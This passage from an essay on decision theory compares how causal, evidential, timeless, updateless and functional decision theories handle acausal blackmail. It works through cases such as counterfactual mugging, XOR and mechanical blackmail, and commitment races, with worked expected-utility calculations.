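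The figures of 89 and 10 match those an EDT Bob reached in the last section. EDT and TDT Bobs can choose differently when the correlation has another source. Suppose Alice has never heard of Bob, but lives in a region where people give generously to strangers and programmers happen to write vengeful algorithms. An EDT Bob who discovers that he is vengeful treats this as evidence that she paid, and he may choose the blackmailing policy to obtain that evidence. A TDT Bob notices that Alice's decision does not depend on his computation's output. He assigns the same probability to her having paid under either policy, as a CDT Bob would, and leaves her alone.

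The case for blackmail also fails if Alice predicts Bob well but doesn't respond to her prediction. Let *r* be the probability that she pays when she expects punishment, and suppose that she never pays otherwise. If she predicts correctly 90% of the time, the blackmailing policy is worth 99*r* − 10 to Bob and leaving her alone is worth 10*r*. Blackmail is better only if *r* is more than about 0.11. If she never pays, *r* is zero, and Bob would lose 10 by punishing her and gain nothing, so he should leave her alone under both TDT and CDT.

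The two theories differ in whether Bob's reason to punish can depend on how Alice responds to threats. A CDT Bob considers her susceptibility to threats when he estimates whether she has paid, but it can't give him a reason to punish her, whereas it is a TDT Bob's only reason to do so.

TDT also lets Bob keep a promise to reward Alice for paying, which he could not do under CDT. The reward is worth 150 to Alice and costs Bob 10. Suppose she pays if and only if she predicts that he would give it to her. A policy of rewarding payment is then worth 90*q* to Bob, and a policy of never rewarding is worth 100(1 − *q*). At 90% accuracy, these come to 81 and 10, so Bob chooses to reward, and Alice ends up 50 ahead when she pays and gets the reward. If Bob can count Alice's prediction in this calculation, it is hard to see why he could not also count it when calculating whether to punish her.

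### After Alice has refused

A TDT Bob who adopts the blackmailing policy expects to carry out his threat one time in ten, when Alice misjudges him and keeps her money. Suppose this has happened and Bob knows it. If he takes her refusal as given, he compares −10 for carrying out the threat with 0 for sparing her, and he spares her, as an EDT Bob would.

But if Alice knows that Bob takes refusals as given, she can work out that he will never punish one, so she has no reason to pay. Bob can collect the expected 89 only if he really would punish her in the one case in ten where it does him no good.

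Counterfactual mugging, in which the predictor asks for money after the coin has landed heads, isolates the difficulty. In 2009, Yudkowsky thought the right answer was obviously to hand over the money, because an agent who expected to meet many such problems would rewrite itself to do so. He added, "But I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'." He wanted the agent to decide as if it didn't know how the coin had landed, but he couldn't formally explain how the choice an agent makes with one body of knowledge could depend on the choice it would make with another.

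Dai's answer was UDT. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he writes the mugging as a short computer program. If the coin lands heads, the program runs the agent's code on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if the code outputs "give $100". If the coin lands tails, the program adds $10,000 if the predictor predicts that the code would output "give $100" on that same input. As before, giving the money has the higher average payoff across the two results.

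The agent makes this comparison even after receiving the input "heads". It still gives tails a nonzero probability, whereas an agent that updated on the input would give it zero. Dai lets the agent ignore a possibility only if, in that possibility, its code never receives the current input and nothing depends logically on its answer. Tails doesn't meet the second condition, because the predictor's payment in that case depends on how the agent would answer "heads".

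We can write Bob's world in the same way. Alice runs a model of Bob's code on the input "Alice refused". If the model outputs "punish", she pays. If it outputs "spare", she keeps her money, and the real code then runs on that input. Suppose her model is right 90% of the time. When an updateless Bob receives the input "Alice refused", he still counts the cases in which she paid, because her payment depended on how his code responds to that input. Across all the cases, outputting "punish" gives him an average of 89 units and outputting "spare" gives him 10. So he punishes her, giving up 10 units even though he knows he won't be paid.

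This result still depends on what Bob believed at the start. If he had initially believed that people like Alice never pay, "punish" would average −10 and "spare" would average 0, so he would leave her alone. So an updateless agent can carry out an acausal threat, but only against the kind of target he initially expected it to work on.

### What TDT does with an observed refusal

The common claim that Bob could carry out his threat is right for UDT if Alice is responsive. For TDT, it depends on when Bob decides. If he chooses a policy before hearing from her, the calculation with *q* applies to him and he chooses blackmail. If he decides after seeing her refuse, whether he carries out the threat depends on the observation term missing from TDT's formula, and the 2010 paper doesn't appear to give a rule for it.

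The paper's main argument for TDT seems not to cover Bob. Yudkowsky defends the theory on "decision-determined" problems, in which an agent's results depend on what she decides, not on how she decides it. He describes an ideal agent, Gloria, who always makes the decision with the best results on such problems, and says that a TDT agent who fully understands the problem will choose as Gloria does. But his definition includes only problems where the results depend on decisions the agent is certain to face. Bob has to decide whether to punish a refusal only if Alice refuses. If she pays, he profits from a decision he never has to make. Counterfactual mugging falls outside the definition for the same reason, since the predictor never asks for the money when the coin lands tails.

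Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky seems to favour acting on the policy even after the agent knows the facts. He writes that in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, any reflectively consistent theory would have the agent leave the extra $1,000 behind. A theory is reflectively consistent if its followers never wish they followed a different one. If Bob considered the matter early enough, he would wish to be a punisher, so this standard appears to recommend that he punish. Yudkowsky wanted a decision theory to meet this standard, but the procedure he described may not meet it.

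A better clue comes from a problem by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert. The driver wants $100 for the trip to town, reads faces very well, and will take the traveller only if he is really going to pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying. A CDT traveller knows that he won't pay and can't hide it, so the driver leaves him behind. Yudkowsky lists this among the problems that TDT already solves. But the traveller decides in town whether to pay, after observing his own rescue. If he took the rescue as given, he would compare losing $100 with losing nothing and keep the money. A TDT agent who pays the driver therefore can't be taking everything she observes as given.

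His claims about the two problems are consistent if TDT uses observations the way Pearl's method for counterfactuals does. The 2010 paper refers to "standard methods for computing counterfactuals" on the output node but doesn't give the steps. In Pearl's method, you first use what you have observed to revise your beliefs about the background facts. Then you set the variable you are asking about and recalculate everything that depends on it, including things you have already observed. In the mugging, the coin toss is a background fact that doesn't depend on the agent's decision, so heads stays heads and she keeps her money. The rescue does depend on the traveller's decision, so when he recalculates, he finds that if he were the sort of person who keeps the money, he would still be in the desert.

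Alice's refusal also depends on Bob's decision. Suppose that before deciding, Bob thought he was equally likely to punish or spare her. After learning that she refused, he is 90% confident that she read him correctly. He then sets his output to "punish", recalculates, and concludes that she would probably have paid. The policies are again worth 89 and 10, so he punishes her.

| Problem | Agent takes every observation as given | Agent recalculates whatever depends on the decision | Updateless agent |
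|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Pays |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, after the rescue | Keeps the money | Pays | Pays |
| Bob, after a refusal | Spares Alice | Punishes Alice | Punishes Alice |

The middle column matches what Yudkowsky said in 2009 about the first two problems. It is still a reconstruction of an unfinished theory, and it is strange because Bob has to reason as if a refusal he has just seen might not have happened. On the more usual reading, in the first column, a TDT Bob spares her. The joint verdict on "TDT or UDT" therefore holds for UDT but is unproven for TDT.

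Even if the middle column is right, punishing Alice differs somewhat from paying the driver. Suppose both predictions are perfect. The driver picks up only people who will pay, so a rescued traveller who pays does what his rescue implied he would. But Alice refuses only if Bob will spare her, so her refusal rules out his punishing her. A blackmailer who would punish a refusal therefore never faces one, and he has to carry out his threat only if his target can predict him wrongly.

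### Determining an outcome without changing it

Bob can do all this without believing that he can affect the past and make Alice pay. Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical puzzles, illustrated the worry with a version of Newcomb's problem in which box B is transparent and contains a slip of paper with a large number on it. The player will receive $1,000,000 if the number is prime, but cannot check whether it is. The Predictor chose a prime number if and only if it predicted that the player would take only box B. Gardner thought it obvious that no act of will could turn a composite number into a prime one.

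Yudkowsky agrees, and replies that no act of will can change the player's decision either. The player still makes the decision, but it is the output of a fixed computation, as settled as whether the number is prime. Yudkowsky suggests that decision theorists say a decision determines an outcome, rather than that it changes the future. A decision can determine an outcome even if the outcome was never going to be different.

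In the same sense, Bob's decision can determine what Alice did long ago without anything travelling from him to her. A causal theorist can accept all of this and still deny that it bears on Bob's choice, arguing that Bob should care only about what his act causes. Bob can therefore follow TDT without believing in time travel, though this doesn't show that he chooses well.

### Supposing that a fixed computation had a different output

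When Bob compares punishing with sparing, his computation actually outputs only one of the two. The other is impossible in the same way that 678 × 987 = 669,168 is impossible. Yudkowsky objects that a CDT agent imagines worlds the agent can see are inconsistent, because one computation gives different answers in different places. He concedes that a TDT agent also imagines impossible worlds. Her justification is that she hasn't finished deciding, so she doesn't yet know which of them are impossible.

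The excuse may be a good one, but she can't work out from it what an impossible world would be like. Ordinary logic doesn't help, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose Bob's computation in fact outputs "spare". Then "if it outputs 'punish', Alice pays" and "if it outputs 'punish', Alice refuses" are both true in ordinary logic. Bob needs a principled way to accept one and reject the other, and finding one is known as the problem of logical counterfactuals.

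A TDT graph gives Bob an answer only because someone has already drawn an arrow from his output to Alice's prediction. The arrow seems harmless if she runs an exact copy of his code. But suppose she has only read a short summary of it, or studied an earlier version that differs in a few lines. Bob can treat her prediction as depending on his choice if a different output from his computation would have meant a different summary, or different behavior from the earlier version. In that case, at 90% accuracy, blackmail is worth 89 to him, against 10 for not blackmailing. Otherwise, she would have predicted the same thing whatever he decided, and threatening her can only cost him money. The physical facts about Alice and Bob could be identical in both cases.

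Yudkowsky acknowledges that causal graphs are poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematics, but he does not look for a better method in his paper. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai gives his agent a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that estimates what would follow from each possible output, and he lists how to handle such uncertainty as an open problem. FDT relies on the same kind of supposition, and there is still no agreed formal account of it. UDT's conclusion that Bob would punish Alice assumes that he can make these estimates sensibly.

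Experiments can't settle the matter directly, since Bob sees only the results of the choice he makes. Yudkowsky nonetheless claims an advantage for TDT, because an agent who tried the other option once, out of curiosity, would get the result she expected under TDT. He imagines a causal theorist proposing a different test, in which an outside force unknown to the predictor pushes the button.

Both tests have a counterpart for Bob. In the first, we let many blackmailers reason their way to punishing refusals and see how often their targets pay. In the second, we take a blackmailer who was going to spare his target and have an unforeseeable hardware fault make him punish her. If the targets are like Alice, the blackmailers in the first test will be paid about nine times in ten, as TDT predicts. In the second, the target will usually have refused already, and punishing her will leave the blackmailer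 10 worse off, as CDT predicts. Each theory correctly predicts the result of its own test, so the remaining dispute is over which test resembles making a decision.

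## When each theory pays as the target of a threat

Alice decides whether to pay before Bob decides whether to punish her, so paying may change how he treats her, but his punishment can't change her earlier choice. Someone who follows CDT can therefore have good reason to give in to an acausal threat, even though she would never carry one out herself.

### When paying prevents the punishment

Let *r* now be Alice's probability that Bob will punish her if she refuses, and *s* her probability that he will punish her if she pays. Paying has an expected utility of −100 − 1,000*s*, and refusing has −1,000*r*, so if Alice follows CDT, she pays when *r* − *s* is more than 0.1. Under the blackmailing policy, *s* is zero, so she pays when *r* is above 0.1, as before. If Bob also punished 30% of the people who paid him, she would pay only if he punished more than 40% of those who refused.

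The threshold of 0.1 is the size of the demand divided by the size of the harm. If the harm to Alice were 10,000 instead of 1,000, she would pay at any probability above 0.01. A CDT target who is almost sure a threat is empty may therefore still pay if the harm is large enough.

Alice is safe from a CDT Bob because of his decision theory, not her own. Suppose she learns there is a 15% chance that his designers built him to punish every refusal automatically. Her expected loss from refusing is now 150, so she pays. CDT has no rule against giving in to threats, so she has a reason to refuse only if paying would cause further trouble, such as encouraging other blackmailers.

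EDT and FDT can lead to the same choice. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that all three theories agree when an agent's act correlates only with things it causes. Suppose Bob's designers fixed his response without considering how anyone like Alice would react, and that she has read his code. An EDT Alice then learns nothing new about him from her decision. An FDT Alice gains nothing by being the sort of person who refuses, because his code would have been the same if her reasoning had ended differently. Both pay when *r* is above 0.1. FDT gives a target a special reason to resist only if the blackmailer's behaviour depends on predicting hers, and some blackmailers would ignore a predicted refusal.

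### When the punishment is already settled

Now suppose that Bob lived before Alice and predicted whether she would give 100 to his heirs. If he expected her to refuse, he hid a device that will cost her 1,000 next week. Otherwise, he hid nothing. Alice knows his policy and that his predictions are right 90% of the time, but she doesn't know whether he hid a device.

A CDT Alice ignores Bob. Paying can't disarm a device that is already there, so however likely she thinks the device is, paying leaves her 100 worse off. An EDT Alice reasons that if she pays, there is a 10% chance of a device, for an expected utility of −200, whereas if she refuses, there is a 90% chance, for −900. She therefore pays, and would at any accuracy of Bob's above 55%.

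An FDT Alice also pays, as long as Bob would have followed this policy whatever she was like. He predicted her choice by modelling her reasoning, so when she imagines that reasoning leading her to refuse, she also imagines that he predicted the refusal and hid the device. This is Newcomb's problem with a punishment in place of the prize. Only a CDT Alice refuses, and nine times out of ten she finds a device. A causal theorist would reply that the devices would have been there whether or not she paid, so paying would only have added 100 to her losses.

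### The termite letter

FDT and CDT agents both refuse to pay in the best-known test case of this kind, which Soares and Fallenstein originally described as "evidential blackmail". An AI system that trades shares believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. A scandal would cost the system $150 million. A researcher who never lies and can predict the system perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then writes a message that asks for $100 million and explains the whole procedure, but sends it only if there is a scandal or the system will pay on receiving it, and not both.

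Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with a homeowner who has heard a rumour that she has termites. An infestation would cost her $1,000,000, and the letter asks for $1,000. They call the problem XOR blackmail, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

| | Owner who would pay | Owner who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 |
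| No termites | Letter; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

An EDT owner who receives the letter asks what she would learn from each choice. If she pays, she can be sure she has no termites, so she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, she can be sure she has them. She much prefers the first, so she pays. But owners who would pay on receiving the letter have termites just as often as owners who would refuse. Her willingness to pay only ensures that the letter comes when her house is sound.

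In the share-trading version, a system that would pay receives the message in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, and so loses an average of $99.6 million to the researcher. Scandals cost it another $0.6 million on average. A system that would refuse loses only the $0.6 million from scandals.

CDT and FDT owners both refuse, but for different reasons. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that the two theories calculate expected utility in the same way and differ only in which facts they treat as open to the agent's influence. CDT includes the effects of her act, while FDT includes whatever depends on the output of her decision procedure.

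The termites depend neither on the owner's act nor on her decision procedure. The letter has already arrived, so it doesn't depend on her act, but it does depend on her procedure, because the predictor worked out in advance how she would respond. A CDT owner treats both the letter and the termites as fixed, so she concludes that paying would lose her $1,000 without affecting the termites. An FDT owner treats only the termites as fixed. She concludes that a policy of paying would not change her risk of termites and would cost her $1,000 whenever her house was sound.

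Suppose both owners refuse, find termites, and then consider what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT owner thinks she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, whereas the FDT owner thinks the letter would never have come and she would have had termites anyway. The CDT owner is imagining that an infallible predictor made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares object to CDT for this, but it does her no harm in this problem.

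Evidential theorists have two standard replies to the chewing-gum case, and neither helps here. According to the "tickle defence", the gene makes people chew by giving them an urge, so someone who notices the urge already has the evidence about her genes and learns nothing more from chewing. But an owner can know her own urges perfectly and still find that, given the letter, paying correlates with a sound house. The other reply requires ratification, which means choosing only an act that you would still endorse if you knew you were going to choose it. An EDT owner who expects to pay still prefers paying, so paying passes this test. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, explains that both defences fail when a bad decision correlates perfectly with a good outcome.

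The exception is an EDT owner who assigns zero probability to paying. She refuses because she can't work out what she would learn from paying, but she has to be certain of the right answer before she begins to deliberate.

David Lewis accused EDT of recommending that people manage the news instead of improving their situation. Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports this charge, but they prefer an example without an extraordinary predictor. In their example, captors toss a coin and will torture a prisoner, John, if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, John sees a light, which is 90% likely to be red if the coin landed tails and 10% likely if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would decide the same way each time.

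If John sees red and doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he does pay, he may have rigged the light himself, so red is weaker evidence and he should be less confident. An EDT John therefore pays to make the warning less informative, while a CDT or FDT John keeps his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this calculation relies on a disputed view about what people should believe when they don't know which round they are in. XOR blackmail doesn't have this problem, so it may be the safer argument against EDT even though its predictor is less realistic.

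The termite case is a poor test of how a theory handles threats, though. In *Termite Dilemma*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, Yudkowsky objects to calling the case blackmail. The predictor didn't put the termites there and won't do anything to an owner who refuses. If she is the kind who refuses, the letter gives her a free warning about her termites. A CDT owner's refusal doesn't show that she would also refuse someone who could hurt her.

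### Mechanical blackmail

In a second problem from the same papers, paying does prevent the harm. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and her target, and publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that sends the target a letter, then publishes the information unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once she starts it. She can predict the target perfectly, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay.

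Yudkowsky and Soares call this mechanical blackmail. In Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and a share-trading AI at least $150 million each, unless the AI pays $100 million.

The program removes the difficulty Bob faced. The blackmailer doesn't need a reason to hurt a target who has refused, because by then she no longer controls what happens. Even a CDT blackmailer would start the program if she was confident enough of getting the money, since starting it causes the target to pay.

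A target who follows CDT or EDT pays. Once the program is running, she loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so paying has better effects (the CDT criterion) and is better news (the EDT criterion). The blackmailer can work this out in advance, so she knows it is safe to start the program.

An FDT target refuses, even with the letter in her hand. Yudkowsky and Soares state their rule in almost the same form as CDT's:

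FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the output *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

As in TDT, the graph *G* includes the outputs of computations. Unlike CDT's formula, the rule has no separate term for conditioning on the observation *x*. The agent uses what she has seen to identify which output she is choosing, such as her response to a letter or to no letter, but she doesn't discard the possibilities in which she would have seen something else.

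She therefore reasons that if her procedure responds to a letter by paying, the blackmailer has foreseen this and started the program, so she loses $1,000. If it responds by refusing, the blackmailer has foreseen that and left the program alone, so she loses nothing. She refuses, and if the blackmailer really is a perfect predictor, the letter never comes. A comment in *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, an online thread about the paper, quotes Soares's explanation that FDT agents refuse because of the effect on the world where nobody blackmailed them, although their observations rule that world out.

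The same rule makes an FDT Bob dangerous, because he will punish a refusal in the same cases an updateless Bob would. So a theory that helps its followers resist some threats can also lead them to carry out threats of their own.

Soares and Fallenstein show how a UDT agent could use mathematical proofs to decide to refuse blackmail. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst: no blackmail (0), paying (−100) and refusing after the virus is out (−150). Starting with the best outcome, it looks for a proof that one of its policies would lead there. It finds none for paying, because a perfect predictor would blackmail an agent that pays. It can prove that refusing would lead to no blackmail, so it refuses. This method works only if each policy has a provable result, so it is unsuitable for blackmailers whose predictions are right only most of the time.

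### How often the blackmailer can be wrong

FDT can deal with imperfect blackmailers by comparing expected utilities. Suppose the blackmailer always recognises a payer, but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*. A policy of paying costs $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 × *e* on average. An FDT target therefore refuses if *e* is below 0.1% and pays if it is above.

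Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% error rate, at which refusing costs the target $900 on average, and she refuses. They say she would pay if the rate were "0.011%". This appears to be a slip for 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100 on average. At 0.011% it would cost $110, and she should still refuse.

If the blackmailer also overlooks some payers, refusing is the better policy at these stakes only if she targets payers more than a thousand times as often as refusers. The required ratio is the harm divided by the demand, so it is much lower in the virus case. If the virus costs exactly $150 million, an FDT system should refuse to pay $100 million even if the researcher wrongly attacks up to two thirds of refusers.

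With Alice's stakes of 100 and 1,000, the threshold is 10%, as in her CDT calculation, but it applies to a different probability. Under CDT, Alice compares it with the chance that this particular Bob will punish her, given everything she has learned about him, while under FDT she compares it with how often someone who would refuse ends up facing such a threat. Suppose that blackmailers like Bob choose their targets by prediction and wrongly threaten 5% of refusers, and that Alice discovers an irreversible threat against her. If she follows CDT, she pays 100 because she is now certain that refusing would cost her 1,000. If she follows FDT, she refuses and loses 1,000, because a policy of refusing costs 50 on average and a policy of paying costs 100.

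FDT's resistance to extortion therefore depends on how well blackmailers predict and how much damage they threaten. If a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage, an FDT target refuses only if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than one refuser in a thousand. Few blackmailers could be that accurate without access to the target's code. Against a less reliable blackmailer, an FDT target pays, as a CDT target does.

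Even when FDT recommends refusing, the unlucky cases are hard to accept. At an error rate of 0.09%, a target who is certain to refuse can tell from the letter that the blackmailer has made a mistake. She could pay $1,000 but refuses and loses $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because they think she is better off being the kind of agent who refuses. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper, rejects the theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

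### Whether TDT leads to the same choices

In the 2010 version of TDT, as in FDT, the termites don't depend on what the agent's computation outputs. The same is true of the gene in Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case. An owner who follows TDT has no reason to pay, whether she treats the letter as given or supposes that it might never have come.

In mechanical blackmail, however, a TDT agent takes her observations as given, on the usual reading of Yudkowsky's theory, which is also found in the Alignment Forum's article on it. Once she has the letter, she compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000 and pays. The reader who started *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* asked which problems FDT could solve that TDT could not, and suggested that mechanical blackmail with an imperfect predictor might be one.

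On the other reading of TDT, the agent recalculates whatever depends on her decision, including the letter. Against a perfect blackmailer, she refuses, because she concludes that a refuser would never have received the letter. Against an imperfect one, she must consider whether the blackmailer is disposed to mistake her for a payer, which her decision can't change.

With the same 0.09% error rate, if the target initially thought she was equally likely to pay or refuse, the letter roughly doubles her probability that the blackmailer would make this mistake, to about 0.18%. Refusing then has an expected cost of about $1,800, so she pays, whereas an FDT target would refuse. If she was confident that she would refuse, the letter is even stronger evidence of a mistake, and paying looks better still. But if she was sure that she would pay, the letter is no evidence of a mistake, so refusing has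 an expected cost of only $900 and she should refuse. As in the Death in Damascus problem, expecting to do one thing can give her a reason to do the other.

So only agents who follow FDT or UDT clearly refuse to pay in mechanical blackmail. TDT is unfinished, and on the usual reading a TDT agent pays, though on another reading it refuses when the predictor is perfect. The table below gives the verdicts for both roles. It assumes that in the case where Bob acts before Alice, he predicts her with 90% accuracy, and that the mechanical blackmailer always recognises a payer.

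| Role and case | Causal link | CDT | EDT | TDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer: Bob, after a refusal | None from his act to hers | Spares her | Spares her | Unsettled; spares her on the usual reading | Punishes her if she is the responsive kind |
| Target: Bob acts later, with a fixed response | Paying prevents punishment | Pays if *r* > 0.1 | Pays if *r* > 0.1 | Pays if *r* > 0.1 | Pays if *r* > 0.1 |
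| Target: Bob acted earlier, under a fixed policy | None from paying to the device | Refuses | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Target: termite letter | None from paying to the termites | Refuses | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Target: mechanical blackmail | Paying stops publication | Pays | Pays | Unsettled; pays on the usual reading | Refuses if the error rate is below 0.1% |

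## Whether the target or the blackmailer gives way when each predicts the other

If Alice follows FDT, she refuses to pay a blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay. If Bob, a blackmailer, follows FDT, he punishes refusals as long as his targets pay when they expect punishment. Each result assumes that the other party reacts to the agent's policy in a known way. This assumption can't hold for both if both follow FDT and can read each other's code. Alice wants a policy of never paying, so that Bob gains nothing by threatening her, but Bob wants a policy of punishing every refusal, so that Alice gains nothing by refusing.

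### The game between policies

Suppose Alice can either be responsive, paying if and only if she predicts that Bob would punish a refusal, or never pay. Bob can either punish every refusal or never punish anyone. If Alice predicts perfectly, the usual payoffs give four results.

| | Bob punishes every refusal | Bob never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is responsive | She pays: Alice −100, Bob +100 | She keeps her money: Alice 0, Bob 0 |
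| Alice never pays | He punishes her: Alice −1,000, Bob −10 | She keeps her money: Alice 0, Bob 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium of this game, Alice is responsive, Bob punishes every refusal, and Alice pays. She would fall from −100 to −1,000 by switching to never paying, and he would fall from 100 to 0 by switching to never punishing. In another, Alice never pays and Bob never punishes. Bob would lose 10 by starting to punish refusals, and Alice would gain nothing by becoming responsive. Selten's method removed the equilibrium with payment because Bob wouldn't punish Alice once she had refused. That argument fails here because a Bob who follows FDT keeps to his policy after a refusal.

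If Alice treats Bob's policy as fixed, she has no reason to adopt a policy of never paying. Being responsive is just as good if he never punishes and 900 better if he does. She can gain by refusing only if her policy affects which policy Bob adopts. Bob's choice depends on the proportion *y* of targets he thinks are responsive. Punishing every refusal is worth 100*y* − 10(1 − *y*) to him, which is positive when *y* is more than 1/11, or about 9%.

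The result therefore depends on who responds to whom. If Bob works out Alice's policy and chooses his best reply, she gets 0 by never paying and −100 by being responsive, so she never pays. If Alice works out Bob's policy and chooses her best reply, he gets 100 by punishing refusals and 0 by sparing everyone, so he punishes.

In his model of the baron and the countess, Yudkowsky assumes that the blackmailer has this advantage, without explaining why he should have it. The baron evaluates each of his tactics by supposing that the countess will accept it as fixed. She can't do the same to him, so he wins. Armstrong points out that two people can't both hold the baron's position, since each would have to be right that the other treats his or her policy as fixed.

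### The regress of mutual prediction

Yudkowsky had already encountered this difficulty in the prisoner's dilemma in 2009. A TDT player doesn't want to cooperate just because she predicts that the other player will. If he would cooperate whatever she did, she would earn more by betraying him. She wants to cooperate only if he will cooperate exactly when he predicts that she will. But he wants the same assurance about her, so his condition refers to hers, which refers to his, and so on without end.

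Yudkowsky used symmetry to end the regress, but Alice and Bob have different options and different things to lose. Their case also lacks a rule for how one party responds to the other, which Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker both have.

The regress appears once we give Alice and Bob subtler policies. Suppose Bob threatens only people he expects to pay. Alice can defeat him by refusing to pay anyone who threatens her because he expects her to pay, while still paying a Bob who would have punished her whatever she was like. Bob can respond by becoming someone who punishes everyone. Alice can then refuse to pay anyone who became a punisher because he expected her to pay punishers. But Bob might become one without considering how she would treat him, and then her rule wouldn't deter him.

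In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a 2024 post by Martín Soto, a commenter finds the same trouble in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve, but they crash if neither does. If your opponent would swerve for someone who never swerves, you want to become a driver who never swerves. To discourage others from doing this to you, you should refuse to swerve for such drivers. But then you have become one of them, and two such drivers crash when they meet.

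*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) proposed that each party settle its commitments before simulating the other, so that it never sees a threat while it can still give in. A commenter raised this problem within days, suggesting that refusing immovable opponents could still deter them because it punishes the earlier decision to become immovable, regardless of how much remains of the person who made it. If people often make themselves immovable to extract concessions, their targets should learn to suspect every immovable opponent.

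In reply, the post's author conceded that the original proposal might have a fatal flaw. An agent seems to do better by adding an exception for opponents who made themselves immovable before they could have known about the exception, since yielding to them can't have encouraged them. But if agents add this exception, becoming immovable in ignorance of it is a winning strategy again. The author said the commenter's argument might be better. That argument works if Bob's earlier decision depended on how people like Alice would respond. Otherwise, Alice is punished for refusing and her refusal deters nobody.

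### The case for refusing

In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky wrote that the problem had an obvious equilibrium, in which agents accept all beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail. He added that proving this formally would require a more fully developed version of TDT. The table above contains one equilibrium in which Alice ignores blackmail and another in which she pays, so he needs a further argument that rational agents would end up in the first.

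Yudkowsky later argued against giving in to threats by comparing a rational agent with a rock. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a LessWrong post from May 2025, quotes the argument and then challenges it. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, "nuke", which costs both players 100 if either chooses it. A player whose opponent can read his code might threaten to nuke her unless she cooperates, while intending to betray her if she does. Armstrong had described this tactic earlier, in *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Yudkowsky points out that nobody has a reason to threaten a rock that always betrays, because the threat can't change what it does. An agent who gives in to such threats therefore does worse than a rock, and could do better by behaving like one. She should still be able to respond to offers that would benefit both sides, which a rock can't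 do.

On Alice's numbers, a rock that never pays gets 0 if Bob recognises it and leaves it alone. A responsive Alice gets −100.

The 2025 post replies that an extortionist does have a reason to attack the occasional rock. If he spared rocks, his other victims would gain by becoming rocks themselves. Attacking rocks keeps surrender the best option for those victims. Bob loses 10 for each rock he punishes and gains 100 for each target who pays, so this policy is profitable if more than one target in eleven pays.

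A commenter on the post tries to work out when refusing is still worthwhile. Refusing deters extortionists who adopted their policy because they predicted that the target would give in, but not those who acquired it through an unrelated process such as evolution. In the commenter's version of the game, two players who cooperate get 10 each. If the target's policy is to give in, everyone extorts her and she always gets 2. If her policy is to answer extortion with the nuke, which gives her −100, and a proportion *x* of her opponents would extort her regardless, she gets 10(1 − *x*) − 100*x* on average. This is more than 2 when *x* is below 4/55, or about 7.3%. The commenter would be surprised if such "natural" extortionists were that common.

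For Alice, the corresponding threshold is 10%, as it was in her version of mechanical blackmail. It is harder to decide which blackmailers count towards it. Another participant in the thread imagines an extortionist who expects most of his targets to be CDT agents who will give in, and accepts the risk of an occasional disaster with someone who won't. He never considered how someone like Alice would respond, so her refusal can't have deterred him. In that case, Alice's best policy depends on what other targets do. If nearly all of them refuse, blackmail is unprofitable and she loses little by refusing, but if many give in, she may meet plenty of blackmailers who punish anyone who refuses.

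The same thread also suggests a more careful extortionist, who threatens only people who will give in and cooperates with the rest when they will cooperate in return. Suppose half of Bob's targets never pay. He averages 45 per target if he punishes every refusal, and 50 if he can identify the refusers and leave them alone. Sparing refusers is therefore better for Bob when their number is fixed, which seems to favour Alice. But if the responsive targets foresee that he spares refusers and become refusers themselves, he earns nothing, whereas he would still earn 45 by punishing every refusal.

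### The symmetry objection and commitment races

Never paying protects Alice only if Bob adapts to her policy. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, asks why she should expect him to, when she has refused to adapt to his. Bob can reason as she does. He may think that many targets will comply if his threat is unconditional, and so decide to ignore her policy. Each then chooses without responding to the other, and each may guess that the other will give way.

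Suppose Alice believes that 5% of blackmailers punish every refusal and that the rest adapt to their targets. She expects to lose 50 if she never pays and 100 if she is responsive, so she decides never to pay. Bob believes that 30% of targets are responsive and that the rest never pay. He expects to gain 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 = 23 by punishing every refusal, so he decides to do that. When they meet, Alice loses 1,000 and Bob loses 10, which is the worst result in the table for both. Both calculated correctly, but they started with different beliefs, and each had decided not to let the other's policy change their own.

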